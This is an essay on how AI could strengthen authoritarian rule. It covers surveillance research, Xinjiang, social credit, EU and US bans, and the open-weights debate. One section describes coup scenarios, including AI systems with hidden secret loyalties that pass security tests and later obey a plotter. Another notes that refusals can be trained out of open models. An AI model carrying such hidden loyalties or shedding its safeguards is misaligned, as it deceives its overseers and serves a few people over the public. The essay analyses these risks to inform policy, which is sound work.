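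The calculation also assumes that enough computing is available. Patel's assumptions imply about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, 20 times what Google reported processing across all its products in October 2025. A government that tried to buy that much at once would drive up the price. It would also need access to the cameras, most of which belong to households and businesses. Money is becoming less of an obstacle, and the law and owners' refusal to grant access are becoming the main ones.

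If AI wrongly flagged one American in a thousand as a threat, the police would have about 340,000 innocent people to investigate. A democratic police force would find such a system useless, but a dictator might not mind, since arresting some innocent people also frightens everyone else.

Some people in the industry want developers to treat AI-enabled mass surveillance as a standard risk. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) proposes tracking the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise people's data at mass scale, much as developers track cyberattacks and biological weapons. The post also argues that the safeguards developers build will matter more than the wording of their contracts. A safeguard inside the model would partly restore the check that human analysts used to provide, as long as the government could not switch to another model.

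### How a small group could take power

Amodei wrote mostly about states that already hold power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how one person or a small group might seize power in an established democracy. They expected AI that surpasses people at most tasks to open three routes to doing so.

The head of a government or army might replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Plotters normally have to recruit officers, any of whom might refuse or inform on them, but this leader would not. Alternatively, people inside an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a system, so that military robots could pass every security test, enter service and then obey the person they were secretly loyal to. A few senior people in a company or government might also keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill in hacking, weapons design, persuasion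 and planning to gather power until nobody could stop them.

Davidson and colleagues proposed several safeguards against coups that use AI. They said AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one corrupted supplier could not control them all. They also said companies should share their strongest systems with several outside parties, and governments should set rules for their own use of AI and oversee the leading developers more closely.

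The first safeguard would restore the second premise by training AI models to refuse illegal orders. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and a model could in principle refuse illegal orders more reliably than a frightened conscript. But somebody must decide which orders are illegal, and a ruler who controlled the training could remove the refusal. Developers also worry about models that resist human control. The usual answer is to let a model decline to help but not act against its users on its own initiative, much as the Russian special forces in 1991 stayed put but did not arrest the plotters.

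A LessWrong commenter on the study described a more cynical outcome, in which leaders who feared a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI companies, so that anyone who did seize power would be on their side. The commenter offered this only as a possibility to consider, but it is the same problem that Patel found in licensing. Closer government oversight protects against a plot inside a company but makes one inside the government easier. Having the legislature and the courts share the oversight would reduce the second danger.

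None of these coups has happened, and two of the routes need AI more capable or more deeply embedded in armies than it was when Davidson and colleagues wrote. AI's hacking ability, which the third route partly relies on, has advanced fastest. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* (2026) is about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computers. It argues that as such skills spread, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a chosen moment. This is a more modest claim than a prediction of takeover by robot army, and easier to believe. But plotters who shut down the power grid would still need people to obey them, and Kapp's coup failed because too few did.

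### Suppliers, citizens and courts

A ruler can't yet use AI for everything that people do. Arrests, searches and prisons need somebody physically present, and a dictator's bargains with generals and businessmen depend on personal trust. This weakens the claim that AI could soon replace everyone a dictator depends on. It matters less for the milder claim that AI could find the dissidents and a few thousand loyal men could arrest them, since Saddam Hussein easily found that many.

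The ruler might also just come to depend on different people. Drones and data centres need engineers, electricity and spare parts, and the chips come from a handful of companies, mostly in Taiwan. A dictator who bought his army from a foreign company could never be sure whom it would obey, because it might have secret loyalties. But engineers are fewer than soldiers, so it is easier to pay them well and watch them closely. They also work far from any crowd of protesters. If they stopped work, the existing weapons would keep working for months, whereas a soldier's refusal takes effect immediately. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a firmer restraint, and Amodei's proposed ban on chip sales is meant to use it.

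Citizens would also have AI, which they could use to find flaws in government software, translate banned news or organise more safely. Amodei answers that they would not have *powerful* AI, and at present nobody runs the strongest models at home. Even if both sides had the same model, a government with a million times more chips could run a million times more copies. How much that matters depends on the task, since a dissident doesn't need a million copies of a model to write one good encryption program.

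Finally, much of this is already illegal in a democracy. An American law has restricted the use of the army as a police force since 1878, and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Amodei doubted these rules were enough. He thought it would probably be constitutional for the government to record everything people say in public places, because people have little claim to privacy there, and that AI could then use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties.

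Amodei may have underestimated the courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police for filming the city from aeroplanes. Although everyone in the pictures was outdoors, the recordings let officers reconstruct people's movements over time. But the law does have other gaps. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to obtain. Amodei's proposal for new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, is a reasonable response to such gaps.

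Such laws would restrain a government that obeys its courts, but they would not stop a ruler who ignored them, which is the case the argument is about. In the past, a ruler who ignored a court had to persuade thousands of officials to ignore it too. The law has always relied on the possibility that officials would refuse, so a legal limit on AI is safest if it also keeps some people in the chain of command, with a right to refuse.

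### Whether control adds to the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share the fear of authoritarian AI but oppose many of the usual remedies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so, as organisations learned to use them. They thought mass surveillance, concentration of power and the decline of democracy deserved more attention than a superintelligence that escapes control.

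From this they argued against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, bans on open-weight models and export controls. They argued that enforcement would need "increasingly draconian measures" because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A policy meant to keep AI from tyrants would also leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, so a tyrant would have fewer places to seize. A flaw in one model could also affect everything built on it.

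They preferred resilience, by which they meant preparing society to absorb harm and recover. Their suggestions included support for a free press, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks, competition among AI developers, and several regulators instead of one. They accepted that open models would make a superintelligence harder to control, and advised governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changed.

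In their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether an intervention should need special justification by whether it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They called chip export controls "modest", but thought such controls could keep dangerous abilities from spreading for a few months at most. To delay the spread for longer, governments would have to control which models and research anyone could publish. Supporters who can't say where they would stop should expect demands for further controls.

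That is a fair challenge to licensing and to limits on open models. It doesn't apply to a ban on using AI to search everyone's messages, because such a ban takes AI away only from a government that wants to misuse it. The tool claim therefore supports limits on governments much more directly than limits on developers. Many people who fear a dictator with AI also oppose a licensing agency, and the two views are consistent.

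The comparison with electricity is less secure. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Armies, like other organisations, usually adopt new tools slowly, which is some reassurance about the third premise. But a small group planning a coup could act without waiting for slow organisations to adopt the technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan observe of attackers in the follow-up.

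Davidson and colleagues warn that concentrated control of AI could lead to tyranny, but they still want more oversight of AI developers. To address both concerns, they propose sharing the strongest systems among several institutions that can check one another. This would give far fewer people access than publishing the weights for everyone.

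## What AI has done for authoritarian governments so far

The idea that AI could free a ruler from depending on people is still largely a forecast. But the Chinese police have been buying AI for more than a decade, and researchers have measured some of the results. Both sides of the AI debate cite China as their main example, though their descriptions of it are often partly wrong.

### Facial recognition and protest

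In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government keep control. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news stories. Among nearly three million government purchasing contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

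Officials bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect unrest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which neither the police nor the protesters choose. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather make a local protest more likely. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone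 had no effect. AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools also had no effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run places.

The main estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Beraja and colleagues also warned against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. But their study is the best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government suppress protest. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This gives some support to the claim that AI can replace the people a ruler depends on, though a police force with fewer patrol officers still has many people who could refuse an order.

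China's Golden Shield shows what surveillance did before AI was very capable. The police began building it around 2000, linking population records to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés, and later added street cameras. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared counties that had completed parts of the system with counties that had not. Those that finished the first phase early went on to spend between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. In the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, the number of political prisoners nearly doubled relative to the rest. That is only about 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, but the records are surely incomplete.

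Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy people has to keep everyone content, for instance with welfare. A ruler who can identify the committed opponents through surveillance can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Welfare spending did grow more slowly in the counties with the system, so people with no interest in politics lost out too. By 2017, however, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu could not tell whether the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or people had learned to hide.

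Surveillance also discourages people from acting in the first place. Xu later found, according to a summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), that digital surveillance deters political participation and can spread quickly because people hardly notice it. The effect of digital surveillance on everyday obedience seems to wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people who get used to being watched revise their estimate of the risk.

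### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has gone furthest in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live and where officials have held up to a million people in camps for political indoctrination. In 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that Xinjiang's police use to access a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and hired a security company to analyse the app. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes how officers enter details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of their car. The system also tracks phones, identity cards, vehicles and electricity use, and prompts officers to investigate people who use more electricity than normal or leave their home area without permission. The app treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as "often avoiding using the front door".

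Human Rights Watch had no password for the app, so it could examine the menus and code but not the records. Leaked government papers that journalists published in 2019 supply some of the missing information. In one week of June 2017 the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps.

Much of this needed little AI. Good Morning America (2019) reported that Human Rights Watch had withdrawn an early statement that the app used Megvii's facial recognition. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that officials also rated residents on a 100-point scale, which a clerk could calculate by hand, and took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it does not target any ethnic group, but deducting points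 for being Uyghur contradicts that. The system did not replace people either. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year while it was expanding the platform.

The app also scores the officials who use it, so their superiors can see who is failing to complete tasks. Dictators have long struggled to check whether subordinates are obeying, and software that records every house visit makes it harder for an official to quietly do nothing. AI could therefore weaken officials' ability to refuse orders well before it can replace the officials themselves.

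Xinjiang comes closer to totalitarian rule than anywhere else in China, with the possible exception of Tibet, because the government there tries to change what people believe and tolerates no independent mosque or newspaper. In the rest of the country, the Communist Party runs a surveillance state that mostly leaves people alone if they stay out of politics. People who do get involved can be watched almost as closely as people in Xinjiang. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who want to petition Beijing about land that local officials seized. They have tried to go there 20 times in recent years, and masked men have stopped them, often before they set out. The men know when to come because of the surveillance, but the state still needs them to stop the family in person.

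### Language models and the missing data

Since 2023 the Chinese government has been adding large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traced this through purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements. It found that the government is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. The government is also paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies see little profit in languages with so few speakers. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for those companies to obey the censorship laws.

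These documents are good evidence of what officials are buying but weak evidence of how well it works. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study, though some of its findings weaken the most alarming accounts. More than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people to judge political and cultural meaning, although Ryan and colleagues expect that need to shrink.

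*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, describes a joke that a WeChat user sent a colleague after a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. The message never arrived. Law writes that people still make the final decision in ambiguous censorship cases, and he thinks it is unclear whether AI has made control much cheaper overall. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on domestic security in 2019 at 1.33 trillion yuan, more than its official military budget.

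Some scholars think AI may even harm an authoritarian government. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that officials whose careers depend on statistics will falsify them, and that an AI trained on the false data will mislead the ruler. Democracies have the same problem, but their newspapers and opposition parties can point out the mistakes.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang of how repression affects AI censorship. Yang used ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so the model has few examples of real dissent to learn from. It became less accurate as repression increased,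 and the drop was larger in a crisis, when people suddenly speak more openly. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

Yang's result fits the protests of November 2022, when crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper against the Covid lockdowns. The sheets had no forbidden words for software to detect. Police later traced many protesters through their phones, but by then the government had begun to drop the lockdowns.

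The data problem affects some uses of AI much more than others. A censor needs to recognise ideas that people have been hiding, but a camera looking for a known face doesn't need anyone's honest opinion, so Yang's finding and that of Beraja and colleagues can both be right. Language models may also be less affected than the model Yang tested, since developers train them on text from all over the world. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author note that data from democracies already helps repressive AI. A commenter on Farrell's article pointed out that the Party has ruled since 1949 by relying on informers and local officials' reports, so it may not need very accurate data to survive.

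### Selling surveillance abroad

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment surveyed 176 countries in 2019 and found AI surveillance in 75 of them, with Chinese companies supplying 63 countries. Just over half of the advanced democracies used it, a larger share than among the most closed autocracies, so having the technology does not make a country a dictatorship. It matters more who can stop the police from misusing it. In Uganda the police used Huawei's facial recognition against people who had joined anti-government protests, and calls for a ban had little effect, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

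Beraja and colleagues studied China's exports of surveillance AI in a second paper in 2023. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it, especially in years of unrest. They did not see this pattern in purchases of AI from the United States or of other advanced Chinese goods. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but a government already becoming more repressive would probably buy such equipment anyway.

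Companies that sell surveillance technology also exaggerate its effects. Huawei said that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya covered by its "safe city" system. In a 2019 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that the police's own figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Critics and buyers who rely on companies' claims are likely to overestimate what the technology does.

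### What social credit is

Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, and Vincent Brussee, who researched China's social credit system for the Berlin think tank MERICS, have both shown that the Chinese government does not give every citizen a score that goes up and down with their behaviour. Many people in the West believe that it does. In 2018 the US vice-president, Mike Pence, called the score "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

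The Chinese government's 2014 plan for a "social credit system" covered a loose collection of policies meant to make people and companies keep their promises. The part that affects individuals most is a public blacklist run by the courts. It names people who could pay what a court has ordered but refuse, and until they pay they can't buy plane tickets or travel on most high-speed trains. By the end of 2018 the list had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket. Most of the rest of the system consists of records on whether companies obey rules, such as those on tax, food safety and pollution. Regulators share these records, so a company that breaks one agency's rules may have trouble with another.

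City points schemes and a private score called Sesame Credit also contributed to the myth. A few dozen cities tried out points schemes. In the best known, in Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain some by volunteering or lose some for traffic offences. Brussee found that most such schemes were voluntary and little used, and offered small rewards such as discounts. In 2019 the central government said that cities could use the scores to reward people but not to punish them. Customers of the payment company Alipay could use Sesame Credit to hire a bicycle without a deposit.

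China's travel restrictions on people with court debts do harm. Chinese courts are not independent, so a court debt can be a political punishment. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not buy a plane ticket because he had lost a defamation case. But democracies also restrict debtors' travel. The United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support.

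Outside Xinjiang, the closest thing to the mythical social credit score was the health code that Chinese people carried on their phones during the pandemic. A red code kept its owner off trains and out of public buildings. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. This episode is stronger evidence for the warning that governments misuse emergency powers than anything in the social credit system.

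### The European bans

The popular picture of social credit influenced the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager gave the example of a citizen who gets a low score for breaking traffic rules or paying the rent late, which affects how officials and banks treat them. She did not mention China, but her example closely resembled what Western newspapers had been describing there. In 2022 the European Parliament warned more directly that authoritarian regimes were using AI to monitor and rank their citizens. The Act does not name any country.

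The final text of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating causes them to be treated badly in an unrelated part of life, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. The Commission had proposed banning this only for public authorities, but the final law also covers companies. Ordinary credit checks remain legal. The Commission's guidelines give examples of banned systems, such as one that a welfare agency uses to look for fraud by considering whether claimants have a foreign spouse or what they post on social media.

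The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law to permit these uses. A court or independent authority must then approve each one, although in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage is legal under looser conditions, and the Act does not apply to national security.

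These gaps matter because Xinjiang's government justified its police platform as a way to fight terrorism. A European intelligence agency could build something similar without breaking the Act, although the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. Another ban comes closer to covering the platform. It forbids the police to predict that somebody will commit a crime solely from a personality profile, but a force could avoid it by adding some evidence about what the person had done.

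The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities could not impose fines until that August, and many governments were late in naming the authorities responsible. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that breaks the rules may not be fined.

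Hungary tested the EU AI Act's bans almost at once. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the police forbid the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Civil liberties groups said this broke the Act, since attending a march is not one of the exceptions. The government could argue that this was not the live search that the Act bans, because the Hungarian system compares still images with official photographs. More than 100,000 people marched in June, and the police then said they would not fine them, apparently more because of the size of the crowd than because of the Act.

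Europe had its own reasons to ban social scoring, so the ban isn't necessarily a bad rule even though its supporters misunderstood China. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal. Ryan and colleagues say that such harm is usually deliberate in China and the result of neglect in democracies, but parents who lost their savings needed protection whatever the cause.

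The mistake did matter, because it drew attention to the wrong danger. China's court blacklist is just a list, so a ban on AI systems would hardly affect it, and the government doesn't need a universal score. In 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO in adopting a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It gave up little by agreeing to the part about social scoring, and it ignored the part about mass surveillance. Legislators who had instead studied Xinjiang would have worried more about police databases that combine many kinds of records, and about the exemption for national security.

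### American cities

In April 2019 The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using software to pick out Uyghurs by their faces. The next month San Francisco became the first American city to stop its police and other departments from using facial recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops and other private businesses.

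Supporters of the bans also had evidence from the United States. In December 2019 a US government laboratory found that many of the face recognition programs it tested wrongly matched black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. The next month police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a program matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image of the thief. Better software would remove the case for a ban based on such errors but strengthen the case for one based on the fear of mass surveillance, because an accurate system can follow more people.

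Several bans on police use of facial recognition did not last. Virginia passed a near-ban on local police use in 2021 and replaced it the next year with a law that permitted many uses. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, when murders were rising. San Francisco kept its ban, but The Washington Post found in 2024 that the city's police had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

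In New Orleans the police went further than the city's new rules, which allowed officers to use facial recognition only to search for particular suspects in violent crimes. The Post reported in May 2025 that since early 2023 a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning faces in the street and alerting officers' phones to matches. The police chief had suspended the alerts in April, after the newspaper started asking questions. A weak law and a secretive police force had brought live facial recognition to an American city, but a newspaper could expose it and make the police respond, which the Yangs in Jiangsu cannot count on.

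## Do open models protect against concentrated power?

Both sides of the AI debate fear that a few people will control the technology, but they disagree about how that would happen. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks's side treats open-weight models as the safeguard, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. Their opponents reply that a copy of a model is little use against a company with a million chips, and that the real danger is an unregulated race.

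### The case against licensing

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want and use it to keep out competitors, an outcome now called regulatory capture. US airlines are a standard example. From 1938 to 1978 they needed a licence from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board admitted no new major airline in that time.

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants something similar. In October 2025 he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Other critics have applied the argument to particular policies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that a ten-person start-up could not comply with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size. The Daily Wire's *Bernie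 Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares a pause proposed by Senator Sanders to India's "License Raj", the post-independence system in which firms needed permits to expand and big firms became expert at getting them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in September 2026 that a pause would protect the firms that already dominate. Marc Andreessen has similarly claimed that officials meant to permit only two or three AI companies.

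Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei sincerely fear AI. That answers the accusation of bad faith, but a company can sincerely support a rule that also hurts its rivals. Amodei's better reply is that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies or less capable models. California's 2025 law, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a rule would not apply to the Examiner's start-up, which could not afford the chips for a frontier model anyway.

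Rules without exemptions sometimes help the largest firms. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped small technology suppliers more often than large ones, making that market 17 per cent more concentrated. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

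Exemptions for small firms do not help a large developer of open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government now informally expects companies to hold back models that are very good at hacking until they have added safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards with further training. A rule that required permanent safeguards would end open models at the frontier, whether or not legislators intended it to. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, but this one would not. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, the Heritage Foundation fears that such rules would block American developers such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

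### A race with a winner

Scott Alexander describes the opposite danger on Astral Codex Ten. If nobody loses control of AI, he expects one company to win the race, much as Google won internet search, but to collect most of what the world now pays in wages. The company's government would not ignore this. It might gradually merge with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government, and voters would not have chosen any of these outcomes.

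Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer, replied that the state has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has. That is true of the twentieth century, but the British East India Company is a serious exception. It governed much of India with an army that by 1803 was about twice the size of Britain's own, and it kept collecting taxes through a famine in Bengal that killed at least a million people. The company's history supports both sides, because it held its trading monopoly by royal charter and the government hardly supervised how it used that privilege for decades.

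Some proposals would restrain the leading companies without requiring licenses. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell start-ups access to their models while competing with those start-ups. Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban these companies from giving rivals worse prices, speed or service than their own products get. This rule is hard to call regulatory capture because it would burden only the dominant firms, though those firms would lobby whoever enforced it.

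### Fascism and feudalism

Critics on the left have compared AI companies to fascists or feudal lords. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that AI sorts people by statistical patterns and decides who gets scarce help, without giving them a real chance to object. He thought this suited governments that respond to a crisis by excluding whole groups, and he wanted councils of workers and local people to decide how AI is used. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal fits his description well, but the comparison leaves out that parliament and the press exposed the scandal and the government resigned.

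The term "techno-fascism" became common in 2025, when Elon Musk's staff moved into federal agencies, and critics of Silicon Valley were still using it in 2026. Kyle Chayka's New Yorker article "Techno-Fascism Comes to America" (February 2025) took it from the historian Janis Mimura, who had used it to describe the engineers and officials who planned industry in wartime Japan and Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Those experts shared power with an army and a state, so the comparison is useful for understanding company staff who take over government functions, but of little use for understanding a company that sells a chatbot.

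No AI company is totalitarian by Friedrich and Brzezinski's list of six traits. None has a mass party, a secret police or a monopoly on weapons, and none requires its customers to accept an ideology. Some do have considerable influence over communication, which is one of the traits. Mussolini's formula also demanded that nothing exist outside the state, whereas many of the executives accused of fascism want the state to leave them alone. The label is more defensible as a prediction, because a company that won the AI race and merged with its government could acquire the missing traits.

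Some writers instead compare concentrated power to feudalism, which was not totalitarian because medieval power was scattered among many lords. Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, argued in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that digital platforms resemble estates whose owners collect rent from everyone who works there. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which supports open models, warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls.

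Paying for a service does not make someone a serf, since a serf could not leave. The closest modern precedent is Pullman, a town near Chicago where a railway-carriage maker owned the houses, shops and library. In an 1885 article, the economist Richard Ely called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses. An ordinary chatbot user can switch to a rival in minutes, but a start-up that has built its product on one company's model is closer to Pullman's tenants. Open weights make leaving easier, because several companies can host the same model.

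### What an open model gives its owner

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for open models in July 2024, in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", when Meta released its Llama 3.1 model. He argued that openness would stop a few companies from accumulating all the power, and that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computers could hold off a small group that misused one. He also acknowledged that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and by August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model, as AI Frontiers noted. The protection he had promised therefore depended on one company's plans, although Meta could not withdraw the models it had already released.

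Microsoft's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Volunteers wrote much of that software on their own computers, but they can't train a leading model that way. Alexander reports that the newest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and that the largest successful training run to be split across many sites reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. He suggests that a frontier model might cost $10 billion by 2030, and doubts that companies will give away a model that expensive.

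Most leading open models now come from China, so the safeguard that American libertarians rely on depends on a few Chinese companies and on the Communist Party's willingness to let them publish. Huddleston (2026) of the Cato Institute replies in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that American policy should not keep competitive open models from developing at home.

Openness has already weakened Chinese censorship in one case. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had the refusals on political subjects that Promptfoo measured. Within a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer questions on those subjects and published it. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if the model had been closed. But much the same method can remove a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

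Alexander estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The Heritage Foundation suggests the gap is much shorter in hacking, where cheap Chinese models might nearly match Anthropic's Fable a month after the White House blocked it. How much the gap matters depends on the threat. A year-old model is good enough for someone who wants political answers that no company has adjusted, but it might be useless against a government whose newest AI finds flaws in everyone's software.

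Memory mostly determines whether ordinary people can run these models. R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running R1 this way takes at least nine chips, which cost about $280,000 in 2025. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the total to about 336 gigabytes. A desktop computer costing about $10,000 could hold that, though it would answer slowly and serve only one or two people at a time. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can run a much weaker model of about 20 billion weights. So a newspaper or a university can own a strong model, while most households must use a weak one or rent a strong one from a hosting company.

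The hosting company may rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Big Tech firms had long paid for AI infrastructure to keep their dominance in cloud computing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that large companies can also use openness to strengthen their position. Google did this with Android, which it gives to phone makers free. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search engine and browser.

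### Plan A's trade

Plan A would try to spread power through published research instead of open weights. From 2030, the United States and China would stop large companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search for copies of the old ones. Companies would have to publish nearly all their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the main mechanism of the plan, since governments would look at one another's research and negotiate over what to ban. Any company with enough chips could use the published methods to catch up. The AI Futures Project forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

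The *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains that weights would stay secret because a leak would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. Krier thought it misleading to describe a plan that bans open weights as close to mandatory open source. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answered that the main benefit of open source is that people can check it, and that they can read training code and data but cannot yet interpret weights. It added that removing the refusals from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

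The second answer is much stronger than the first. One commenter would rather have the weights, because more of today's tools for examining a model work with the weights alone. The public could check less than the slogan suggests since, as one of the plan's defenders then conceded, most of the training data would sit in a closed database that outsiders could fully audit only with the help of AI.

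Publishing research also gives power mainly to organisations with data centres. Ten competing companies would be much better than one, especially under different governments, but a citizen would still have to ask one of them for access. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and drop the publication rule, which would be worse than either today's situation or the full plan. It could also tell foreign companies to block its citizens, and he expects they would obey.

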